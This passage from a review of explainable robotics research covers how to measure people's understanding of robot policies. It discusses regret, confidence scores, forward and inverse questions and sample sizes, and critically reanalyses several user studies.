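A package robot like the one in the 2022 study by Lee and colleagues loses 1 point for each action and 3 more for crossing mud. Its goal might be four squares to the east, with mud halfway. If it goes north once, east four times and then south once, its reward is −6.

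| Predicted path | Matching steps | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, east four times, north | 4 of 6 | −6 | 0 |
| East four times, through the mud | 3 of 6 | −7 | 1 |
| North, east five times, west, south | 5 of 6 | −8 | 2 |

The person who predicted the last path has the most matching steps but the highest regret, because their robot overshoots the goal and has to come back. The person who sent it round the south side has no regret, since that route is just as good. This person understands what the robot is trying to achieve, but if they moved north to get out of its way, they would step into its path. Regret is therefore the better measure of whether people know the robot's priorities, but matching steps or squares are better if people need to know where it will be.

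In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) used regret to evaluate lessons that adapted to people's test answers. Regret was 43% lower than with a baseline method. Because regret depends on the size of mistakes as well as their number, this does not mean people predicted 43% more paths correctly. Average regret could fall a lot if a few people stopped making very large mistakes, but might hardly change if many people corrected small ones. Reporting the share of optimal paths as well would help distinguish these cases.

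Regret also depends on the layout, since some layouts offer more ways to lose reward. A good baseline is the path someone would predict if they knew only the goal. In the example, this is the straight line through the mud, which has a regret of 1. Random movement is a poor baseline because nobody expects a robot to wander.

### Confidence and response time

Two people can give the same answers but differ greatly in how certain they are, and a confidence rating can capture this difference. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, participants chose which of four paths best matched a car's driving style, then rated from 1 to 7 how closely each path matched it. Such ratings show which answers people trust more, but the ratings themselves can't be marked right or wrong.

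The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better. If the nurse gets six of eight questions right and is 90% sure of every answer, each right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her average is 0.21. Her colleague, who also gets six right but is only 75% sure each time, averages 0.19.

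People get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting their confidence honestly. If the nurse thinks she has a 70% chance of being right and says so, her expected score is 0.21. It would rise to 0.25 if she claimed 50% and to 0.30 if she claimed certainty.

This version of the score has a weakness. Someone who knows nothing about the robot, guesses among three actions and honestly reports a 33% chance of being right averages 0.22, almost the same as the nurse. To separate the two, the tester can ask for a probability for every action and add up the squared differences. The guesser then averages 0.67, while the nurse averages 0.44 if she splits her remaining 10% equally between the other two actions.

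Confidence should stay separate from the share of correct answers, because people's confidence can differ from their accuracy, as Gebellí and colleagues found among nursing staff. The most useful detail about the nurse is that she is just as sure about states 1 and 2 as about the rest, so she would have no reason to check before sending for more blood.

Response time can add information about how people reach their answers. A person who needs a minute to work out what the robot will do may understand its policy but be unable to use that knowledge in time when the robot comes towards them. Response time might also help to distinguish someone who memorised the table from someone who knows the rule, because the person who memorised it might have to go through all eight lines to find every state that leads to waiting.

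Response times are hard to interpret on their own. A very fast answer may come from someone who didn't read the question, and a slow one from someone who was interrupted. Inverse questions often take longer simply because they have more text. The safest approach is to compare times on the same question and report accuracy alongside them. If people who received an explanation also spent twice as long on each answer, some of their advantage in accuracy may come from the extra effort.

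### Comparing forward and inverse scores

A tester who uses both kinds of question should report their scores separately, because an average can hide the difference between them and depends on how many of each kind the test includes. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* reports an overall score of 81.1% for two forward questions and one counterfactual question, on which people did worse. With one question of each kind, the average would have been about 80% for the same level of understanding.

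Each score also needs its own chance level. Suppose people get 60% of forward questions right with three options, and 55% of inverse questions right with four. Chance is 33.3% for the forward questions and 25% for the inverse ones. Dividing the gain over chance by the largest possible gain gives (60 − 33.3)/(100 − 33.3) = 40% for the forward questions and (55 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 40% for the inverse ones. This calculation has the same weakness as the correction for guessing, since it assumes that people who don't know the answer guess blindly.

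The difficulty of individual questions can also make people seem to reason better in one direction when they don't. If the forward questions cover states 1 and 2 and the inverse questions have only full-battery distractors, the nurse gets every forward question wrong and every inverse question about charging right. She seems to reason better backwards even though she used the same rule for both.

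Das and Chernova had a similar problem. Their participants judged 16 failures without explanations, then 16 different ones. Every group except one received explanations for the second set. All the groups improved strongly on failures with two combined causes, including the group that never received an explanation. Das and Chernova suspect the later scenes were easier. Because they compared improvement between groups, they could still see which explanations helped.

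Writing the questions in pairs can limit the problem. For example, a forward question describes state 2, and the matching inverse question gives the action "proceed" and offers state 2 among the options. The distractors can still make one question in a pair harder, so the tester needs several pairs. Half the participants should answer the forward question first in each pair, because answering either question may help with the other.

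### Models of people and questions

Some people are better at the test than others, and some questions are harder. *Mixed-effects logistic regression* accounts for both differences, unlike a simple average. It predicts the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An explanation that raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, for example, doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3.

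For a test with both kinds of question, the model could be:

log(odds of a right answer) = baseline + explanation + inverse + (explanation × inverse) + person + question

"Explanation" is the effect of an explanation on forward questions, and "inverse" is the difference between inverse and forward questions for people who got no explanation. The product term measures whether the explanation helped more with one kind of question than the other. These are *fixed effects*, which are the same for everyone. The last two terms are *random effects*, which let each person and each question differ from the average.

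Without the term for people, the analysis would treat ten answers from one nurse as answers from ten nurses, and would overstate how certain the result is. The term for questions matters when the tester wants the conclusions to cover similar questions that were not in the test. Estimating it well takes more than two or three questions of each kind.

*Item response theory* gives each person an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. A common form that allows for guessing is:

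P(right) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(*b* − θ))

Here *c* is the chance of a right answer for someone with very low ability. If *c* is 1/3, a person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 67% chance of being right, and a person one unit more able has an 82% chance. In ordinary logistic regression, the chance falls towards zero as ability decreases. Item response theory also lets a tester compare people who answered different questions, as in the adaptive quizzes by Qian and colleagues, if the tester already has good estimates of each question's difficulty.

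The basic version of the model assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. The nurse and her colleague break this assumption, because the states that are hard for one are easy for the other. The model would estimate that they have about the same ability and treat their opposite errors as noise.

### How many people to test

Suppose a tester expects 75% of people with an explanation and 60% of people without one to answer a single question correctly. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

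*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.75 and *p*₂ = 0.60, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 people per group.

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people. If any two answers by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the tester must multiply the number of answers needed with one question per person by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions each person answers. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so the tester needs about 420 answers per group, which 42 people can provide.

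| Questions per person | Correlation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 150 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 42 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 83 |

Asking twenty questions instead of ten reduces the number of people needed per group by only six. At this correlation, the tester would still need about 30 people per group however many questions they asked, because people differ from one another.

These figures assume two separate groups of equal size, a two-sided test, the same questions for everyone, no dropouts, and correct estimates of the scores and the correlation. A pilot study can help estimate the correlation. The number of people needed depends most on the expected difference. If the explanation raised accuracy from 60% to only 70%, the tester would need about 350 people per group with one question each, or about 100 with ten. Testing whether an explanation helps more with forward questions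 than with inverse ones usually takes even more people, because both gains are uncertain.

Extra participants do not help to determine whether one particular person understands the robot. Pink and colleagues calculated how many questions an exam would need to classify someone correctly at least 95% of the time. In their model, people know the answer to a certain share of questions, guess among five options on the rest, and should pass if they know at least half. The exam needed three questions for someone who knew 85% of the answers, 17 for someone who knew 25%, and 370 for someone who knew 55%.

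## What the tests have found about explanations

Researchers have tested several ways of explaining a robot's policy, including examples of its behaviour, written rules and decision trees. *Measuring User Understanding in Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Gebelli, Pramanick and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews how such studies measure understanding. Three of its eight authors, Love, Andriella and Alenyà, also tested the ARI robot.

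Rong and colleagues surveyed 97 papers on explainable AI studies with people, and only 38 measured understanding in any way. Studies with robots have mostly used forward questions. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers compared each explanation with, because several studies had no group without an explanation.

### Examples of a car's driving

The robot in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* was a simulated self-driving car in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with one other car nearby. In some situations it had two possible strategies. To merge into an occupied right lane, it could speed up and go in front of the other car or slow down and go behind it. If it came up behind the other car, it could stay there or change lanes to pass. If the other car was following too closely, it could change lanes or speed up. In all remaining situations, the other car made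 no difference.

Huang, Held and colleagues wrote software that chooses examples from 21,216 situations to teach people how the car weighs safety against efficiency. The software uses a model of how people learn. In one model, a perfect learner can tell whether a path is the best one under any set of weights, and rejects every set for which it isn't. A single example was enough to teach this learner, because even tiny differences in the car's path ruled out all the other weights. In the other models, people miss small differences. In one of them, the learner rejects a set of weights only if it would have taken the car well away from where it actually drove.

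The researchers recruited 191 people online and excluded 30 who failed an attention check. The remaining 161 each saw the examples for one of six learner models, then answered six forward questions, one for each strategy. Every question offered four paths, two for each strategy open to the car. The score for each answer was the person's confidence from 1 to 7, made negative if the answer was wrong.

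People did best with the examples chosen for a learner who compares paths by physical distance. They scored significantly higher than people who saw the single example chosen for the perfect learner (*p* = 0.025). This result probably overstates the best model's advantage, because Huang and colleagues picked it out of five after seeing the scores. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a *p*-value below 0.01.

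In a follow-up, 28 people watched the car in eight random situations, as if they had happened to see it drive. The best model's examples led to higher scores than these random ones, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.23). The single example seemed to do worse than the random ones. Seeing more examples did not in itself help, as the number of examples had almost no correlation with scores (*r* = 0.03).

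Which strategies people had seen mattered more. They did well on strategies that appeared in their examples. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, people who had watched the car merge in front of another tended to expect that it always would. The nurse made the same mistake when she generalised from one trip. The robot could correct this by also telling her about a trip in state 2, when it carried on with a low battery because the item was urgent.

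Huang and colleagues therefore added examples so that every strategy appeared at least once, and tested 53 more people. Examples that combined the best learner model with full coverage led to significantly higher scores than random examples (*p* = 0.049), but random examples with full coverage did not (*p* = 0.159). The first result is only just significant, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses.

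The paper also reports a marginal benefit of coverage overall, with *F*(1, 107) = 1.82 and *p* = 0.07. But an *F* of 1.82 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.18. The 1.82 may be a *t* value misprinted as an *F*, since a *t* of that size would give 0.07.

### Lessons in which people choose the examples

Software chose every example in the driving study. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) tested whether people learn more if they can ask for examples themselves. Each of the 24 participants learned the policies of three simulated robots. One did rescue tasks in a set order, another drove to the nearest odd-numbered door in a room, and the third picked waste off a conveyor belt.

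For each robot, participants could see 25 examples of its action in a particular state. They learned each robot by a different method:

- *Software only.* Software that used Huang and colleagues' method chose all 25 examples.
- *Own choice.* Participants set up states themselves and asked what the robot would do.
- *Mixed.* Participants decided how many examples to set up themselves and how many to leave to the software.

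Qian and Unhelkar rotated the methods, so eight people used each method with each robot. The test had 20 next-action questions per robot, half about random states and half about states the researchers had designed. At the end of the test, people ranked the robot's goals.

On average, people predicted 75% of the actions correctly. They had the most trouble with the navigation robot, even though it had only 400 states, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. The navigation robot sometimes drove backwards, which may have surprised them. How hard a policy is to explain seems to depend on what people already expect, as well as on the number of states. Everyone saw examples before the test, so the 75% doesn't show how much the examples helped.

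People scored higher with the mixed method than with software alone for all three robots, and about the same as with own choice. The teaching method had no significant effect on predicting actions (*p* = 0.17) or ranking goals (*p* = 0.22), although Qian and Unhelkar conclude that interactivity improves understanding. The most striking result was for the recycling robot, where people scored 90% with the mixed method and 68% with software alone. Qian and Unhelkar call this difference of about 22 percentage points a 32.1% improvement. An ordinary *t*-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a *p*-value of about 0.02, but the researchers singled out this robot from three, and each group had only eight people.

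The mixed method also differed from the software-only method in two ways. It let people choose some examples, and its software used a different procedure to select the rest. Either difference could explain a gap in scores.

The results for people who chose which cases to ask about are easier to interpret because no software selected the cases. They did about as well as people given the mixed method, which suggests that they could often tell which cases they needed to ask about. Letting people choose may not work for someone with a confident misconception, such as the nurse, who has no particular reason to ask what the robot does when its battery is low and it is carrying urgent blood.

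### Inverse questions about a physical robot

In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) asked both forward and inverse questions about a real robot that sorted blocks on a table. The robot picked up tall red blocks first, then tall green, small red and small green ones, and used their positions to break ties. It put tall blocks in one bin and small blocks in another.

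Their inverse questions asked participants to build a state instead of naming or choosing one. For example, participants had to place at least four objects so that the robot would pick up a tall red block from location 6. Formally, the question gives an action *a* and a set of conditions, and participants must produce any state in S(*a*) that meets the conditions.

This solves the problem of several states leading to the same action, because any of them counts as correct. The tester can check an answer by running the policy on it, and there are no distractors to write or eliminate.

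However, one suitable state is enough for a correct answer, so the format tests precision and not recall. If the nurse were asked to create a state in which the delivery robot waits, she would choose state 5 or 7 and be right, and the tester wouldn't learn that she has left out state 1. To find this gap, the tester could add the condition that the battery must be low, and the nurse would wrongly reply that no such state exists.

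After a pilot with six people, Qian and Unhelkar ran an experiment with 24. Everyone could practise on a simulation, where they watched examples chosen by software and set up examples of their own. One group could also try things out on the real robot. The test had ten forward and five inverse questions about ordinary situations. Another 15 forward questions covered situations the robot was not designed for, such as two objects in one place, unfamiliar objects or different lighting. To answer these, people had to predict how the robot would interpret the scene as well as what it would do.

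| Practice | Ordinary situations (10 forward and 5 inverse questions) | Unexpected situations (15 forward questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 97.2% | 75.0% |
| Simulation and real robot | 100% | 81.1% |

The paper combines forward and inverse scores for ordinary situations, but a minimum inverse score can be worked out. The percentages are consistent with two groups of 12 people, with each group giving 180 answers. If so, the simulation group made five mistakes and the other group made none. Even if all five mistakes were on inverse questions, people answered 115 of the 120 inverse questions correctly, or 96%.

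People can therefore do very well on inverse questions after a few minutes' practice, at least if they can build the state themselves and the policy is a simple order of priorities. The scores are too close to the maximum to show whether inverse questions were harder than forward ones, or whether the real robot helped with either.

Participants had more room to improve in unexpected situations. The group that used the real robot gave 146 correct answers out of 180 and the other group gave 135, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.20). The real-robot group had also practised for longer, about 13.5 minutes on average against 3.4, which could explain any real gain.

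Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people could guess correctly, without testing, that the robot would ignore objects it didn't recognise. Participants with access to the real robot did test such cases. One replaced the green blocks with green markers and a packet of chewing gum, and another put a shoe on the table.

### The same rule as a tree, text or program

Examples leave people to infer the policy, but an explanation can also state it outright. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared four ways of presenting one policy for a simulated self-driving car:

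- a decision tree, which leads through a series of yes/no tests to an action
- a paragraph of text that software generated from the tree
- a simplified text with indented lines
- a short program made up of "if" and "else" statements

All four contained the same information, so a difference in scores would have to come from the format.

The 231 participants, recruited online, first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next set of actions from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. Afterwards they answered the same four questions with one of the explanations in view.

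On the second attempt, people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text (standard error 0.37, *p* < 0.001), and about 1.1 more than people with the generated paragraph (standard error 0.35, *p* < 0.01). Both estimates adjust for people's scores on the first attempt.

Everyone answered twice, so a second chance to think can't explain why people did better with one format than another, but it does make it hard to tell how much any format helped compared with no explanation. The test measured how well people could use an explanation in front of them, not what they had learned from it. Someone with the tree could check each condition against the clip and follow the branches to an action, which is close to what Lipton meant by simulatability.

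Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that took confidence into account:

Score = Σ *c*(after) × δ(after) − Σ *c*(before) × δ(before)

For each question, δ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The score is the sum of δ × *c* with the explanation minus the sum without it. It can be positive even if no answers change. Someone who gets three of the four questions right both times scores 0.8 if their confidence rises from 0.6 to 1 on every question.

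On this measure, people with the tree scored 2.52 points higher than people with the simplified text, and people with the program scored 1.41 points higher. But for people with little computing experience, the tree's advantage over the simplified text was 2.16 points smaller and the program's was 1.44 points smaller.

These figures may mean that the tree helped only the 46 of 231 participants who reported any computing experience. The standard errors are about the size expected if the advantages of 2.52 and 1.41 applied to those 46 and the reductions applied to the other 185. The tree's advantage for the larger group would then be 2.52 − 2.16 = 0.36 points, with a standard error of about 0.25, and the program's would be roughly zero. Neither would be significant. The paper doesn't include the full regression, so this reading is uncertain, and it is also unclear whether the results for the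 number of correct answers apply equally to both groups.

Participants' opinions of the formats did not match their scores. They rated the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program, and the program the hardest to use. One person called the program "functionally useless" for the task. A hospital wanting to explain its delivery robot to nurses would therefore need to test the formats on nurses, because people used to reading code may get more out of a tree.

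Tambwekar and Gombolay also varied the ending of the introductory video. Half the participants saw the car crash and half saw it reach a finish line, although the policy was the same. People who saw the crash viewed the car's explanations less favourably, but they predicted its actions just as well.

### Practising with mistakes

Narayan tested two additions to lessons that already included examples, practice questions and feedback. The robots were the taxi that avoided mud and one that could pick up a skateboard to make moving easier. During practice, 14 people only predicted the robot's path, while 13 also had to explain their predictions in writing. The other 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave the correct path and explained it. Anyone who made a mistake saw the right path next to their own.

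The wrong paths were typical errors from an earlier study with the same lessons. A similar exercise for the delivery robot might show it heading for the charger with urgent blood on board and ask the nurse what is wrong. This would confront her with her own mistake, but only because whoever wrote the exercise already knew about it.

Everyone took a test immediately after the lessons, and 30 of the 39 took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The type of practice had no significant effect on how many paths people predicted correctly, either immediately (*p* = 0.53) or later (*p* = 0.87), or on regret. The robot mattered more, as people did better with the taxi than with the skateboard on the immediate test (*p* = 0.015).

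Narayan's abstract reports better retention for people who saw wrong paths and explained their reasoning. Both groups that wrote explanations gave more correct answers on the second test than on the first, while the group that only made predictions gave fewer. But these changes did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.59 for correct paths and 0.23 for regret).

Only eight of the 13 people who explained their own predictions returned, compared with 12 of the 14 who just predicted. If people who struggled with the explanations were less likely to return, the eight who did may have been unusually good at remembering the policy.

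The study could easily have missed a useful benefit. With about 13 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in teaching method. Narayan estimates that 20 to 40 people per group would be needed. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may have skipped the extra thinking the exercise was meant to encourage.

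### Do different questions rank explanations alike?

An explanation that leads to higher scores on one type of question may not do so on another. Suppose one explanation leaves people with the nurse's rule and another leaves them with her colleague's. The explanations would tie on forward questions but not on inverse ones:

| Test | Nurse's rule | Colleague's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forward questions about all eight states | 75% | 75% |
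| Naming every state that leads to each action (average overlap) | 61% | 50% |
| Building one state that leads to each action (average chance of success) | 83% | 50% |

The last row is calculated by assuming that people choose at random among the states they think would work. The colleague does badly on both inverse tests largely because he doesn't think any state leads to charging. The nurse does especially well at building states because her sets for waiting and proceeding are incomplete but contain no wrong states.

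The experiment with the sorting robot can't show whether real explanations rank differently on forward and inverse questions, because the combined scores were nearly perfect in both groups.

Comparisons between other types of question give mixed results. In the study of counterfactual trajectories, the three ways of choosing examples ranked in the same order on both tasks. But in Lee, Admoni and Simmons's 2022 study, the better way of choosing examples depended on whether the layouts were easy or hard.

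In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal found that different explanation methods helped people answer forward and counterfactual questions. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and did not test robots or ask inverse questions. In forward tests, the only clear benefit came from using LIME on data in tables. LIME estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. In counterfactual tests, the method that clearly helped showed people similar cases from the training data.

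A plausible reason is that the two tests require different information. People can predict an output if they know which features count for and against it. To predict the effect of a change, they also need some idea of how far a feature must move before the output changes. Inverse questions also require people to know which combinations of facts lead to an action.

### Which explanations helped, and whom

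The clearest improvement came from showing people the whole rule as a decision tree, rather than as text, while they answered forward questions. This benefit may have depended on computing experience. Weaker evidence suggests that examples help more if they cover each of the robot's strategies and suit the way people learn. Love, Andriella and Alenyà reported a benefit from giving a reason for a single decision by the ARI robot, but this is uncertain because their published figures conflict.

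Researchers disagree about whether software should choose the examples. Huang and colleagues found that software-chosen examples worked better than random ones once they had added coverage. In the study by Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, people who received personalised examples were better at ranking the robot's goals. But in the 2022 study of interactive teaching, people who chose all their own examples did about as well as those who had help from software. These results can all be true, because many random examples are uninformative, while people who choose their own can go straight to the cases that puzzle them. Software would be most useful for cases that people wrongly think they understand, so a good test would compare software-chosen and self-chosen examples on those cases alone.

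Most of the non-significant results come from small studies. The comparisons of interactive teaching, physical practice and written explanations had 8 to 14 people per group, so they can't rule out worthwhile benefits. The participants were mainly university students and people recruited online, who had no job to do alongside the robot and so could give the questions their full attention, unlike a nurse in the middle of a shift.

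## What people think they understand and what they can predict

Many studies measure understanding only by asking people to rate how well they understand a robot. These ratings are worth collecting because the question takes a few seconds to answer, works for any robot, and doesn't require the tester to run the policy, choose states or write distractors. But people cannot notice that they are missing a fact they have never come across. The nurse would probably give herself a high rating for the delivery robot, because she has not yet seen it break her simplified rule.

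### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, found the same overconfidence about much more familiar things, such as zippers and can openers. They called it the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People believe they can explain how something works in more depth than they really can. Their procedure, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, had five steps:

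1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

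People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) describe the same difference in adults before testing whether children also overestimate their understanding.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely reasons why people overestimate how well they understand a system. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They rarely practise explaining things, and they have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain. People can nearly always say something when asked how a robot decides, so they may not notice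 a gap in their understanding as readily as they notice that they can't name a country's capital.

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who use AI explanations. They asked 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online to imagine lending money through a website. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default and shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower contributed to it. Participants' sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it. The researchers had predicted this partly because facts can interact, so one fact can matter a lot for some borrowers and hardly at all for others. Urgency interacts with other facts in the same way in the delivery robot's policy.

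Writing an explanation might not lower the nurse's confidence, though. She can write "it charges when its battery is low" without hesitating, and the sentence has no obvious gap. She would discover her mistake only if the tester asked about state 2 and then told her the answer.

People may rate their understanding lower after a test without having found their mistakes. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) report three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. This challenges the usual account, that ratings fall because explaining something reveals gaps in people's knowledge of it. A tester who quizzes people about a robot could check for a general loss of confidence by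 also asking them, before and after the quiz, how well they understand an unrelated machine.

### Five weeks with a patrol robot

Gebellí and colleagues measured both objective and subjective understanding in a working hospital unit. Their patrol robot, which alerted staff to possible hazards, ran day and night for five weeks and entered rooms 7,656 times. The 31 participants were nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants, only two of whom had helped to design the system.

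Staff filled in a questionnaire before any contact with the robot, again after a hands-on tutorial, and then once a week. This produced 105 questionnaires, an average of 15 per round. Each time, staff first rated their general understanding, then answered six questions with five options each. For every answer, they also rated how sure they were from 1 to 7 and said where their knowledge came from.

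The objective score was the share of correct answers. The subjective score was how sure people were on average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It correlated strongly with the general rating (*r* = 0.80), so Gebellí and colleagues treated it as a measure of subjective understanding.

They called a feature *learnable* for a particular person if that person had had some access to the answer, and *unlearnable* otherwise.

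| Question | Kind of question | What made it learnable |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after someone presses "I handle it" in the app? (two versions) | Forward, but mainly about the app | Attending the tutorial |
| What will the robot do after a closed-door alarm? | Forward | Working alongside the robot |
| What should be done when the robot is obstructed? | What staff should do | Working alongside the robot |
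| How does the robot detect a standing person? | Mechanism | Requesting a related explanation in the app |
| How does the robot detect closed doors? | Mechanism | Requesting a related explanation in the app |

None of the six is an inverse question. (The paper's text lists a button question instead of the one about obstructions as learnable through work, but the button questions were already learnable from the tutorial, so this looks like a slip.)

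Nineteen people answered both before and after the tutorial:

| Features | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | Objective | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Learnable | Subjective | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Unlearnable | Objective | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Unlearnable | Subjective | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Every change was significant except the change in objective scores on unlearnable features (*p* = 0.37). The tutorial made people much more confident in their answers to questions it had not covered.

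Gebellí and colleagues then compared the 67 weekly questionnaires with the number of hours each person had been logged in to the robot's app:

| Features | Correlation with objective score | Correlation with subjective score |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.62 |
| Unlearnable | −0.40 | 0.30 |

People who had used the app more were more confident in their answers about both learnable and unlearnable features. They were not significantly more accurate on learnable features, and they were less accurate on unlearnable ones. Gebellí and colleagues had not expected this negative correlation. They suggest that the robot sometimes works differently from what people intuitively expect, and that daily use does not correct these expectations.

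The reasons staff gave for their answers fit this account. Over the weeks, they increasingly cited "using the robot" for answers they felt fairly or very sure about, but "I guess it" remained common throughout for answers given with moderate confidence. Gebellí and colleagues suspect that as people get used to a system, they become more confident in everything they believe about it, including what they have only imagined.

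Another possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio works. After a month of scheduling patrols and clearing alerts, a nursing assistant may feel that she knows how the robot works, even when the question is about its sensors.

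### How much the hospital scores show

Guessing among five options gives an average score of 0.20, and several of the objective scores are close to that. On learnable features, the published averages correspond to 5 correct answers out of 38 before the tutorial and 16 afterwards, compared with about 8 from guessing. On unlearnable features, they correspond to 18 out of 76 before and 23 afterwards, compared with about 15 from guessing. The tutorial clearly taught people something, but more than half of their answers on learnable features were still wrong immediately afterwards. The gain on these features also comes from two nearly identical questions about one button in an app.

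A lack of information doesn't fully explain the negative correlation on unlearnable features, because scores near chance have little room to fall. Newcomers may have guessed well, or regular users may have settled on the same plausible wrong answer. In the weekly rounds, the questions on unlearnable features were mostly the two about sensors, so a person usually scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a few lucky answers could change the result considerably.

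The 67 questionnaires also came from at most 31 people, but an ordinary correlation treats them as independent. If they contained only as much information as 31 independent questionnaires, the correlation of −0.40 would still be significant (*p* of about 0.03), but the correlation of 0.30 would not (*p* of about 0.10). Even with 67 independent questionnaires, a correlation of 0.30 would give a *p*-value of about 0.01, not the published 0.004.

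Different people answered in different weeks because of holidays and shift changes, so the correlations reflect differences between heavy and light users as well as changes in the same people over time. Staff who were confident with technology may have used the app more and rated themselves higher from the start.

A comparison by length of experience has the same weakness. Gebellí and colleagues compared questionnaires from people who had worked with the robot for up to a week with those from people who had worked with it for at least a month. The experienced group had higher subjective scores on both learnable features (0.58 against 0.36) and unlearnable ones (0.45 against 0.27), while objective scores hardly differed. None of these differences was significant, but the reported *p*-values are odd. The gap in subjective scores on learnable features is 0.83 standard deviations, which would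 normally give a *p*-value of about 0.005 with the stated group sizes of 23 and 28. The paper reports 0.10. All four *p*-values for this comparison are close to what groups of nine would give, and the reason is unclear.

The learnable and unlearnable questions also differed in type. Once the robot was in use, the learnable questions were mainly about what the system does and what staff should do, while the unlearnable ones were about how it works. People are usually more overconfident about mechanisms than about procedures, so ratings and accuracy might have diverged on the sensor questions even if staff had received some information about the sensors.

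The finding after the tutorial is the most reliable, because it compares the same 19 people on the same questions. It shows that confidence can rise without a clear gain in accuracy. It doesn't show how well staff could predict the robot, because only one question was about what the robot itself would do next and the paper gives no separate score for it. The gap between the subjective score of 0.53 and the objective score of 0.42 doesn't measure overconfidence, because the two scales have different units. Gebellí and colleagues advise comparing only their trends.

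### Directions to a hidden treasure

In another recent study, ratings and results agreed. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied how-to explanations using a game in which people look for treasure in a maze-like grid. Fifty people who could see the whole of each map wrote 1,200 messages across 24 maps to guide a partner who could see only nearby squares.

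Zhou and colleagues ranked the messages with a simulated listener. A language model turned each message into instructions that a planning program could follow, and the program tried to reach the treasure. If the instructions failed, it asked the language model to interpret the message again. Each message received a score:

U = −α × (average number of interpretations) − β × (length of the shortest successful path) + γ × (share of attempts that succeeded)

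The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Zhou and colleagues used the scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad message for each map. A new group of 50 people then rated how helpful these messages were. Another 150 people each used one message per map to find the treasure, and 50 more searched without a message.

People rated the good messages most helpful and the bad ones least helpful, with ratings differing by about 18 points per quality level. Those who received messages took about 7.7 fewer steps than those who received none, and each increase in quality level saved about 3.7 more. Messages that gave directions also did better on both measures. They led to paths of 25 steps on average, compared with 34 for messages without directions. Messages that only described where the treasure was, such as "top-left corner", received an average rating of 25, compared with 62 for directions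 alone and 64 for both together.

People's ratings didn't always match how well the simulated listener followed a message. People gave high ratings to 15 messages that the listener often failed to follow. These averaged 35 words, about twice the length of the 19 messages that worked well for the listener but got lower ratings. They also contained more directions and exact step counts. Raters may have taken detail as a sign of care. But a person might cope with a long message better than the program did, so the mismatch doesn't show that these ratings were wrong.

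### Why ratings worked for the treasure hunt

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. What follows is inference, because neither study tested any of these possibilities.

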